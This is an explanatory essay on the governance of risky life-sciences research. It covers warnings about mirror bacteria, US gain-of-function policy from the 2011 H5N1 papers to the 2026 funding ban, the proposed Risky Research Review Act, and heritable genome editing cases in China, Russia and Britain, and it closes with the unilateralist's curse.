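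A more recent warning concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that the immune system and many enzymes recognise molecules by shape, so they often fail to act on mirror versions. This makes single mirror molecules attractive as long-lasting drugs. A bacterium made entirely of them might cause infections the body could not fight, and it might spread without natural enemies, although it would find fewer nutrients it could use.

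In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had previously hoped to create such bacteria. The scientists thought this was at least a decade away and would need major advances and large investments. According to UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*, they said that nobody should make mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the bacteria would be safe, and that funders should refuse such projects but research on mirror molecules should continue. They opposed making mirror bacteria even with engineered weaknesses, the kind of safeguard Asilomar had relied on.

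Some immunologists were less convinced. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) quoted a Dr Perrin, who said the discussion had neglected the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs that might work. Settling the question directly would require making the organism. Researchers can test narrower questions, such as how immune cells react to mirror molecules, but a cautious government would have to decide before it had the kind of evidence that let the NIH relax its rules.

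The campaign against mirror life has so far produced more statements than rules. At a February 2025 conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, nearly 100 experts signed an appeal against creating it, according to ECOticias. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that Britain's main public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders.

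The matter became somewhat more urgent in 2026. BBC Science Focus reports that in March the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already built several of the parts. In July the research organisation RAND published a strategy for preventing anyone from creating it. RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that watching the technology develop and managing its harms as they appear would not work, because the first success could make containment impossible. The strategy depends on cooperation with rivals. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, it advises the United States to work openly with China in particular, since an agreement among allies alone might start the race it was meant to prevent.

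National leaders may be starting to take an interest. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reported that an American government document on high-risk research mentioned mirror organisms, and that Trump and Xi Jinping were supposed to put a ban on the agenda of their September meeting. The article described common standards as something the two countries could still adopt, which suggests they had not agreed on any.

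## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous, 2011–2026

In 2011, two laboratories made a deadly flu virus more contagious. In the United States, Barack Obama's administration later paused some research of this kind, Donald Trump's first administration restarted it, and Joe Biden's administration widened the review of such experiments. In his second term, Trump banned federal funding for part of the work. The government enforces all these rules through federal funding, so a privately funded laboratory can largely ignore them, as companies could ignore the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines.

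### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with NIH funding, produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic and which genetic changes health officials should watch for.

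When the two groups submitted papers to leading journals, the government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which it had created in 2004 to advise on biological research that people might misuse. Like Oppenheimer's committee in 1949, the board could only make recommendations. In December 2011 it advised leaving out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused this kind of work for about a year.

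The board reversed its advice at the end of March 2012, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier's revision made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and nobody had found a workable way to share the withheld details only with the people who needed them. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained to the NIH that officials had planned the meeting to produce a vote for publication. The experiments were finished before the board saw them, so it could advise only on how widely to share the results.

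Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had funded the work, argued in 2012 that the benefits outweighed the risks because nature was more likely than a laboratory to start a pandemic. Even if he was right about nature, the experiments were worth doing only if they reduced the natural danger by more than they added to it. Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of the research who quotes Fauci's argument in *The Fauci factor*, objects that nobody had weighed the risks and benefits before the dispute began. He also points out that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus, which the flu experiments could not have predicted. This point is weaker, since one pandemic does not make flu research useless, and H5N1 has spread among American dairy cattle since 2024.

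When experts did estimate the danger, they disagreed enormously. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who both favoured tighter controls, estimated that one laboratory doing such work for a year had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that such a pandemic would happen less than once in billions of years. A president could therefore find a reputable scientist to support almost any view of the risk.

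### From pause to review

| Date | President | Change | Projects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Obama | Pause in funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious | 21 at first; the NIH later exempted 10 |
| December 2017 | Trump | End of the pause; departmental review of work likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen | 3 by early 2023 |
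| May 2024 | Biden | One policy for all federal funders, covering more pathogens | Few if any, since it was due to start in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Trump | Suspension of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and an order for a new policy | Dozens by that summer |
| July 2026 | Trump | Ban on federal funding for such research, with review of borderline work | Unknown until agencies apply it |

Laboratory accidents prompted the pause of 2014. That summer the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its workers might have breathed in live anthrax, and that one of its laboratories had accidentally mixed H5N1 into a sample of a milder flu virus. Government workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox virus on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories avoided mistakes.

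During the pause, the biosecurity board studied the issue and concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of the research needed extra review. Obama's science office issued guidance for that review in January 2017, days before he left office. Trump's health department adopted a version of this guidance in December, so the policy of his first term was largely Obama's. The NIH lifted the pause the same day.

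Under the 2017 rules, a group of officials from across the health department reviewed a project before the NIH could fund it. But the group normally saw only the projects that the NIH sent. *A Risky Review of Research* (Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz, 2024) gives the best-known example of this problem. The NIH had funded experiments on hybrid coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation, and decided that the rules did not cover them.

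In 2023 the biosecurity board recommended broader rules, and the Biden administration issued them in May 2024. Researchers and their institutions would assess projects first, and their funding department would then review the most dangerous ones. Institutions had a year to prepare, but in late March 2025 three organisations, one of them representing research universities, were still asking for a meeting about how the rules would work (American Society for Microbiology, *ASM, ABSA and COGR Request Clarification on DURC/PEPP Policy*, 2025). On 5 May, the day before the rules were due to take effect, Trump signed an executive order to replace them.

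His order suspended the most dangerous work and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy (Roic AI, 2025). The deadline passed in early September 2025, and the office approved the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In the meantime, researchers worked under a suspension whose limits nobody had fully defined. In the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy*, a group of scientific societies objected to "arbitrary research suspensions".

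### The ban of 2026

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the new policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans projects that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and that could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more contagious, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, recreating an extinct agent, and making a mirror organism. Projects that might produce one of these outcomes may still receive funding after a review. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in countries on a list of concern, and they must assess other risky work abroad.

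Earlier American policies relied heavily on lists of pathogens. The new one covers any organism or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or equipment, so it can apply to organisms that do not exist yet. But it leaves scientists with difficult judgements, because it attaches no numbers to its thresholds. A "substantial risk" of a forbidden outcome puts a project under the ban, while a "non-trivial likelihood" sends it to review. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for life sciences for up to five years, so it has good reason to report almost everything or to avoid such research.

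The policy is also unclear about whether virologists may alter a virus when testing a vaccine requires it. It does not forbid developing essential medical products, and a footnote calls for weighing a project's contribution to them against the possible harm. But elsewhere the policy rules out dangerous research "in any circumstance".

Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways that are anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The microbiologists' society told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson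 welcomes the ban and believes it covers experiments like those of 2011.

A single review body of officials and specialists will examine the borderline projects, normally within 90 days. It can only make recommendations to the agency that wants to fund the work, although the policy calls it "independent". It may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work is not dangerous, which corrects one fault of the 2017 system.

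Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create this body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, although another passage of the policy allows them until January. Universities had until 16 January 2027 to set up review committees, so the government could meet every deadline without completing the system by the end of 2026. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued the guidance and set up the reviews. If they use all the time allowed, the suspension, which Trump expected to replace within four months, will last at least eighteen months.

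In August 2026 the NIH also proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines, which followed the Asilomar conference, with a policy that would cover all biological hazards but ease the requirements for low-risk research (NIH 2026). The public had until 19 October to comment.

### What moved each president

Obama's pause is the easiest to explain, because three embarrassing accidents at federal laboratories would have pushed almost any president to act. Little public evidence suggests that he held a strong personal view of the research. His science office, the NIH and the advisory board did most of the work on the policy, and they settled on a review much less restrictive than the pause.

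Trump's two terms are an unusually good test of how much a leader's temperament matters, because he presided over opposite policies. In 2017 his administration let the research resume. In April 2020, when a reporter asked him about the money going to the Wuhan institute, he promised to end it. The NIH cancelled EcoHealth's grant within days, but Trump did not change the general rules. In 2025 he suspended much of the research. His appetite for risk is unlikely to have changed that much, so something else must explain most of the difference.

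The belief that COVID-19 came from a laboratory may have changed both Trump's perception of the risk of research that makes pathogens more dangerous and his political incentives. Nobody has shown whether the virus came from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan, and American intelligence agencies disagree, mostly with low confidence. Someone who thinks a laboratory caused the pandemic will naturally consider such research very dangerous. But the belief was also politically useful to Trump, since it put the blame on China and on American health officials whom many of his voters distrusted. His public decisions do not show whether risk perception or incentives mattered more.

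Biden's own views are hard to infer from his administration's policy, which came out of the advisory board's review at a time when Congress was also pressing for tighter controls. In December 2022 he signed a spending law with provisions on risky research abroad, which the Trump administration later cited as part of the authority for its own policy. Some members of Congress went further and wrote a ban on gain-of-function research into two spending bills. AIBS (2024) joined other scientific organisations in opposing this "blanket ban".

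Party politics is much easier to see in the treatment of Fauci. In January 2025 Biden pardoned him in advance for anything he had done since 2014. On 29 July 2026, the day after the NIH announced the new policy, Fauci refused to answer a Senate committee's questions about the government's response to the pandemic (Associated Press' *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026)). The committee's Republican chairman, Rand Paul, had released more than 1,000 pages of Fauci's diary, which Paul said showed Fauci's private doubts about where the pandemic came from (KERA News' *Senate Homeland Security committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress* (2026)). A week later the committee voted 8–7, along party lines, to hold Fauci in contempt (CNN's *Republican-led Senate panel will ask Justice Department to charge Dr. Anthony Fauci* (2026)).

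Yet the parties disagree much less about oversight than about Fauci. In September 2024 the same committee had approved Paul's bill for a new review board by 8–1, and the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, was a sponsor. Some tightening was therefore likely whoever won the 2024 election. But Kamala Harris would probably have let Biden's rules take effect, and it is very unlikely that she would have suspended dozens of projects a year before defining the ban. Trump's 2025 order is a fairly strong case of a leader changing the pace of research, at least for a time. Whether the change lasts depends on how agencies apply the new policy and on the next president, who could replace it as easily as Trump replaced Biden's.

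### The proposed independent board

Paul and Peters want to put the review into law, where a president could not simply withdraw it. U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board with these features:

- It would have nine members: an executive director who is a distinguished life scientist, five other life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. None could have been a federal employee in the previous three years.
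- The president would appoint them for terms of four years, with a limit of two terms, after considering names from the senior members of two congressional committees. Only the executive director would need the Senate's consent.
- The president could remove a member only for reasons such as neglect of duty, misconduct or incapacity, and would have to report the grounds to Congress within ten days.
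- No agency could fund high-risk research without the approval of a majority of the board, which would also set minimum safety and security conditions for the work.
- The board would have 120 days to decide. In an emergency, an agency could fund a project temporarily if it had no answer after 15 days.
- It could have up to 25 staff besides the director, and Congress could give it $30 million a year.

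The main argument for the board is that the NIH should not judge the safety of work it wants to fund. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* calls for a commission without agency biases or private financial interests. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist, argues in Biosafety Now's *Historic Biosafety Law Advances with Strong Bipartisan Support!* that the law would replace decades of self-regulation. The history since 2011 partly supports this argument. NIH leaders defended the bird flu experiments their agency had paid for, and the NIH granted the exemptions from the 2014 pause and decided that the Wuhan work did not need to go through the 2017 review.

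Robert Redfield, a former CDC director, goes further and claims that such a law could have prevented the COVID-19 pandemic. That could be true only if the pandemic started with research that depended on American money, which nobody has established. People can support an independent board because they object to an agency judging its own projects, whether or not they believe the agency caused a pandemic.

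Jay Bhattacharya, then a Stanford professor, also supported the bill in 2024, saying that scientists would no longer have "carte blanche to regulate themselves". As NIH director, he announced the 2026 policy, which leaves the final decision with agencies like his own. He may not have changed his mind, since only Congress could give a new agency the binding powers in the bill.

Scientists who oppose the bill worry most about its scope. The American Society for Microbiology complained in *ASM Comments on Risky Research Review Act* (2024) that terms such as "gain of function research" were unclear and did not match other federal definitions. After Paul revised the bill, the society called the new definitions a step in the right direction in *ASM Responds to Approval of Risky Research Review Act* (2024). Koblentz and colleagues still found ambiguities. They also objected that the board could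 widen the definition of risky research by majority vote and could extend its oversight to any federally funded life sciences project, however safe. Federal agencies spent $42.5 billion on the life sciences in 2020.

Richard Ebright, a Rutgers chemist who supports the bill, believes its definitions would cover less than 0.1% of biomedical research. His estimate and the description by Koblentz and colleagues can both be accurate, because he is counting the projects that must go to the board and they are describing the ones it could choose to call in. Congress could remove the board's power to call in projects, or limit it to cases where the board suspects a false declaration, without weakening the review of the most dangerous work.

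The other main objection is that a project might be delayed by five months, because an agency would have to notify the board 30 days before making an award and the board could then take 120 days. The microbiologists' society wanted a limit of 30 to 60 days. According to The American Conservative's *Rand Paul*, the former NIH official Carrie Wolinetz warned at a Senate hearing in July 2024 that making pathogen research too hard would leave the country less prepared for the next threat.

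The emergency procedure would help with a vaccine against an outbreak that had already begun, and ordinary seasonal flu research is exempt. Neither provision would do much for a team studying a bat virus that might cause an outbreak in ten years. A project that lasts several years can probably tolerate a single delay of five months, but interruptions could be worse. If a virus unexpectedly became more contagious during an experiment, the researchers would have to pause within 24 hours, and the board could take another 120 days after the agency referred the case. A review is also most useful at that point, which suggests giving work already in progress a much shorter deadline instead of an exemption.

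Koblentz and colleagues also fear political pressure. The bill gives two congressional committees access to all the board's records, including the committee that voted to hold Fauci in contempt. A scientist who might have to explain an unpopular decision to that committee could hesitate to join the board, or could vote to refuse anything controversial. Board members' protection against removal by the president may also be weak. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several agencies with similar protections, and the Supreme Court let the dismissals stand while the lawsuits continued.

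Many of the critics' complaints apply at least as strongly to the policy Trump issued while Congress was considering the bill. The bill covers dangerous human pathogens and a list of named agents, and Koblentz and colleagues judged it narrower overall than Biden's rules. Trump's 2026 policy covers any harmful organism. Scientists therefore face a broader and vaguer rule than the one many of them opposed in 2024, and no independent body makes the final decision.

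The bill has moved slowly despite support from both parties. The committee formally reported the earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2024), in December 2024, too late to pass before that Congress ended. Paul and Peters reintroduced it in March 2025, and the committee advanced it on 30 July, according to AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025*. In June 2026 PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act* still listed it as awaiting a full Senate vote and the House version as in committee. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

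## Heritable human genome editing in China, Russia and Britain

Editing human embryos mostly endangers the resulting children and their descendants, and it cannot start a pandemic. But as with research on dangerous pathogens, one scientist or one government can go ahead while all the others hold back.

The best-known tool is CRISPR, which biologists adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. A piece of RNA guides an enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA, where the enzyme cuts it. The cell repairs the cut, often with small errors that disable the gene. The enzyme may also cut in the wrong place, or edit only some of an embryo's cells, so a test on a few cells can miss a harmful change. Newer methods called base editing and prime editing do not cut both strands of the DNA and are more precise.

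### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third baby with edited genes was born to another couple in 2019. He Jiankui had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already reliably prevent a father from passing the virus to his child, so the girls gained very little from the experiment. Even someone with a high tolerance for risk therefore had no good reason to approve it.

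Investigators in Guangdong province reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had secretly begun organising a team, which included foreigners, in June 2016. According to the official summary quoted in *Making sense of it all*, he recruited eight couples using forged ethics papers. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team had other people take the blood tests for them.

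It is less certain what officials knew. The investigators said He Jiankui had raised the money himself, and his university said it had been unaware of the work. The news site STAT later reported that project documents named government bodies as funders. The provincial authorities had an interest in blaming one man, but no public evidence shows that national leaders knew of the experiment. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised the experiment on its website as a breakthrough, then deleted the article. Someone there evidently expected a Chinese first to be welcome. Several American scientists had also known or suspected what He Jiankui was doing but did not stop him.

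More than 300 Chinese scientists signed a letter denouncing He Jiankui's experiment, according to BioEdge. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. *Human genome editing* reports that the court also fined him 3 million yuan and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. The writer Shao Bowen, cited by BioEdge, argued that the verdict stretched the law because only ministry regulations from 2003 had forbidden the experiment. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* contrasts the three-year sentence with maximum penalties of 10 years in Britain and 20 in France for similar conduct. That comparison exaggerates Chinese leniency, since courts seldom impose the maximum.

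The government then filled the gap in the law:

- The Civil Code of 2020 requires medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos to follow state rules and not to endanger health, offend morals or harm the public interest. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes this as the first such provision in Chinese law.
- An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, with a maximum of seven years in prison.
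- In July 2024 the science ministry issued an ethics guideline that calls any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not permitted", as Wei (2024) reported in *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*.
- The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) took effect on 1 May 2026. It covers new biomedical techniques generally, including gene editing in patients.

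Scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory if they do not start a pregnancy, according to *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China*.

### Do Chinese leaders accept more genetic risk?

*The worsening divergence of biotechnology* (2023) attributes differences between countries to "risk culture", the institutional, political and social values a country uses to weigh a technology's benefits against its dangers. It describes China's rules as relatively permissive and adaptable, and predicts that these rules, together with more than $100 billion of public money, will help China lead in gene therapy and genome editing.

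The paper's own examples make it hard to rank whole countries by their tolerance for risk. The United States is permissive about genetically modified crops but restrictive about embryos. The European Union is strict about crops and medicine but more lenient about industrial uses. Russia banned growing modified crops, then in 2019 announced a $1.7 billion programme that included thirty gene-edited varieties of plants and animals. The paper also acknowledges that Chinese culture has reservations about experiments on people. It does not measure risk attitudes separately from the policies they are supposed to explain, so its argument is circular, like inferring a leader's temperament from a single gamble.

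Heritable editing is weak evidence for the claim about Chinese leaders. He Jiankui hid his work from the authorities, who imprisoned him when they found out. In July 2019 a party commission chaired by Xi Jinping approved plans for a national committee on the ethics of science. Implanting an edited embryo is now a crime in China, whereas the United States relies on a restriction in its spending laws.

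The evidence is stronger for editing that patients cannot pass on to their children. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl with a rare developmental disorder died a week after doctors at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai injected an experimental gene-editing treatment. City News Service's *Shanghai Dismisses Researchers After Probe Into Child's Death in Gene Therapy Study* gives the findings of the official inquiry. The hospital's ethics committee had approved the treatment without adequate safety evidence or the extra documents it had asked for. The researchers did not promptly report warning signs from a safety study on primates. The consent form mentioned serious complications but did not prominently warn of death. The girl's family had contributed 5.3 million yuan to the work, and members of the research team had accepted money and gifts worth about 1.06 million more.

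The committee stopped the study after she died, but the researchers published related work in *Nature* in February 2026 without disclosing her death. The authorities announced a full investigation only after the journal *Science* reported the case that summer. In November they dismissed two researchers and, according to Global Times' *Shanghai probes gene-editing study after child's death*, barred both from publicly supported science programmes for five years. The Standard's *Second child dies in gene-editing trial in China within months* reports that a boy had also died in August 2025 in a separate trial run by the company HuidaGene. HuidaGene said it had informed regulators.

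Joy Zhang, who studies science governance at the University of Kent, finds the girl's case more worrying than He Jiankui's because it involved established scientists at one of the country's leading universities. Antena 3's *Au plătit 860.000 de dolari pe un experiment*, which relays her comments to CNN, explains that China lets hospitals run small first-in-human studies of some therapies with less supervision than ordinary drug trials. Other countries have similar arrangements, which can speed up life-saving treatments.

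Incentives explain this pattern better than a general taste for genetic risk. Gene therapy offers China a valuable industry and a chance to overtake the United States, while edited babies had brought it only embarrassment. The 2025 regulation, signed by Premier Li Qiang, reflects both incentives. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *China's New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game* (2025) describes it as an attempt to fit both a "powerful engine" and a "sensitive brake". In April 2026 the health ministry proposed further rules to close loopholes that had let some institutions profit from experimental treatments, according to Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026). The Shanghai case took place before the regulation came into force, so it does not show whether the regulation's controls work.

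### Rebrikov and Putin

In June 2019, while He Jiankui awaited trial, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov told *Nature* that he wanted to produce more edited babies. He ran a genome-editing laboratory at the Kulakov centre, a large state fertility hospital in Moscow. At first he too planned to disable CCR5, this time for women with HIV who did not respond well to drugs. He soon turned to an inherited form of deafness. If both parents are deaf because each has two faulty copies of the gene GJB2, all their children will be deaf, so a clinic cannot select an unaffected embryo. This gave Rebrikov a better medical case than He Jiankui had, although deafness is not fatal and many deaf people do not consider it a disease.

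Two years earlier, at a youth festival in Sochi in October 2017, Vladimir Putin had said that scientists might soon be able to create a person with chosen characteristics, such as a brilliant mathematician or musician, but also a soldier who fought without fear, compassion or pain. He said the result could be worse than a nuclear bomb and that people should not forget the ethical basis of their work. His remarks were a warning, though some news reports treated them as a sign of ambition.

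The Russian state has also shown enthusiasm for genetics. Putin ordered the genetics programme announced in 2019, and the government gave a leading role in it to the Kurchatov Institute, headed by his long-standing associate Mikhail Kovalchuk. The programme's published aims concerned agriculture, medicine, industry and biological security, so this does not amount to support for edited babies.

Evidence about the role of Putin's family comes from press reports. In September 2019 Bloomberg, citing people with knowledge of the event, reported that Rebrikov's plan had been discussed at a closed meeting that summer. It said the participants included Maria Vorontsova, an endocrinologist widely reported to be Putin's elder daughter. Her presence would show that people close to Putin were interested, but not what she told him or whether he took a position.

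In October 2019 the Russian health ministry said, in line with the World Health Organization (WHO), that it was premature to start pregnancies with edited embryos. Rebrikov said he would not implant one without official permission, and there is no public evidence that he did. The ministry's statement appears to have been a general refusal rather than a ruling on a formal application. Nobody outside the government knows whether Putin made the decision, left it to the ministry or had no view. Billions of roubles were going into respectable genetics, so a second scandal a year after He Jiankui's would have hurt almost any Russian leader. Rebrikov depended on a state hospital, which made the refusal easy to enforce.

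### How Britain said yes

Britain regulates embryos through the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which Parliament created through a 1990 act. A clinic or laboratory needs the authority's licence to create or use human embryos outside the body, and working without one is a crime. The authority can refuse an application, attach conditions and inspect the premises. Oppenheimer's committee could only advise. The NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA rules only on recipients of its funding, whereas the British authority's powers also cover private clinics.

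Mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty DNA instead of editing it, is the clearest example of how the system works. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause fatal disease. Doctors can move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A daughter born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the change is heritable.

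| Date | Step | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | A new act let ministers propose rules allowing the technique | Parliament |
| 2011–2016 | Expert panels reviewed its safety four times, and the authority consulted the public | Nobody directly, since the panels only advised |
| February 2015 | The House of Commons approved the rules by 382 to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48 | Either house |
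| December 2016 | The authority decided that clinics could apply | The authority |
| March 2017 | A clinic in Newcastle received a licence | The authority |
| From 2018 | The authority considered patients one by one | The authority |
| July 2025 | The Newcastle team reported eight births | |

David Cameron, then prime minister, supported the change, perhaps influenced by having had a severely disabled son. But members of Parliament voted according to conscience rather than party orders, and Cameron could not have licensed a clinic himself. A more cautious prime minister could have delayed the work by withholding the rules, but a more impatient one could not have skipped the authority's review.

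The slow route still allowed the work because it separated two decisions, each of which could end in approval. Parliament decided whether the technique was acceptable in principle, which gave opponents a fair chance to defeat it and made the law clear to scientists. The authority then decided the narrower questions of whether the evidence was good enough and which patients had no better choice. A moratorium has no such path to approval unless somebody also decides what evidence would end it and who will judge that evidence.

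The eight babies were healthy when the team reported on them, though some carried low levels of the faulty mitochondrial DNA. Eight young children are too few to establish long-term safety. The process was also less open than its public consultations suggest, since outsiders learned of the first births in 2023 only through a newspaper's freedom of information request. It was slow as well. The authority did not begin considering patients until 2018, three years after the vote, and some women may have become too old for treatment in the meantime. In 2016 an American doctor, John Zhang, announced that he had used a version of the technique for a Jordanian couple and transferred the embryo in Mexico to avoid American restrictions.

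Britain's 1990 act, as amended, forbids clinics to implant an embryo whose main genome has been edited, and the authority cannot license an exception. It can license research, and in 2016 it let the biologist Kathy Niakan edit embryos that her team could not implant or keep beyond 14 days. A photograph in KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* shows her laboratory, now in Cambridge, using base editing in 2026. British scientists can therefore gather evidence on safety, but only Parliament can decide whether to allow the birth of edited babies.

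### The most optimistic actor decides

A Russian or British refusal to allow heritable genome editing does not bind clinics in other countries. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this makes mistakes likely even if everybody means well. Suppose several people can each carry out a project that would affect everyone, and each goes ahead if they estimate that its value is positive. Some will overestimate the value and others will underestimate it, but only one needs to act for the project to happen. The outcome therefore depends on the highest estimate rather than the average, which is the "unilateralist's curse".

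If each of N independent actors has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five actors and a 10% chance each, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the five instead voted and followed the majority, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance would fall below 1%.

The most permissive government can matter more than the average one. Bostrom and his colleagues point out that obeying national laws may only move the problem from individuals to countries, since the country with the most favourable view of a project is the one most likely to allow it.

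The paper suggests three remedies. First, the actors can share their evidence and reasoning, though they may still disagree. Second, they can become more cautious by asking why nobody else has gone ahead. In the paper's model, where the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1, four people acting alone should each proceed only if they estimate the project's value at 1 or more, rather than anything above zero. Third, they can leave the decision to the group, by a vote or through an institution, even if they still think the group is wrong. The pause before Asilomar is one of the paper's examples.

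The 41% is an illustration, not an estimate for embryo editing. Real scientists and governments watch one another, so their errors are not independent. Rebrikov knew how the world had reacted to He Jiankui, and his government cited the WHO. Self-interest has the opposite effect. In the model everyone wants the common good, but He Jiankui stood to gain fame and a company stands to gain customers. He Jiankui also forged his ethics papers, and the remedy for that deception is enforcement rather than humility.

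Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite error. If five countries must all consent to a good project and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 came close to such a rule when they said that heritable editing should wait for "broad societal consensus", without explaining how to recognise it.

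*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, objects that unilateral action has historically done more good than harm. Bostrom and his colleagues accept that this may be true, and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would probably have disapproved. But they answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse.

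In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a good example for the critics. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's work on it, partly on ethical grounds. They carried on with private money, the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and Britain built its licensing system afterwards. But they were treating infertility, for which their patients had few alternatives, and they did not deliberately alter anyone's DNA. Acting alone would be harder to defend where a mistake could pass to later generations or, as with a pathogen, to strangers.

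### International norms and the new companies

No worldwide treaty specifically governs heritable editing. After He Jiankui's announcement, the WHO appointed an expert committee, which published a governance framework and recommendations in July 2021. The committee advised governments on how to build oversight and called for a research registry and a way to report illegal or unsafe work. A reporting channel might have helped in 2018, when several scientists had heard about the experiment but had no obvious place to take their concerns. Researchers who want to hide their work will not register it, and the framework depends on national governments because the WHO cannot license or punish anyone.

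In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members had an interest in protecting ordinary gene therapy from another scandal, but were also well placed to judge the technical risks. The call has no legal force. A fixed term gives researchers time to collect evidence, but its expiry would not itself show that the technique was safe.

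The American restriction does have legal force. Since December 2015 Congress has attached a rider, a condition on spending, to the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It stops the agency from considering any trial that would use embryos with a heritable modification, and a trial cannot lawfully begin until the agency has considered it. The rider also blocks mitochondrial donation. A president alone cannot remove it, but it lapses unless Congress renews it. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (September 2026) described the ban as still in place.

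The British authority can examine an application and refuse it, or tell the applicants what further evidence they need, but the FDA can do neither. Americans who want to go further must therefore change the law or leave the country. A reporter told KQED that the San Francisco company Preventive was considering other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing was legal. Alta Charo, an American bioethicist, told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism".

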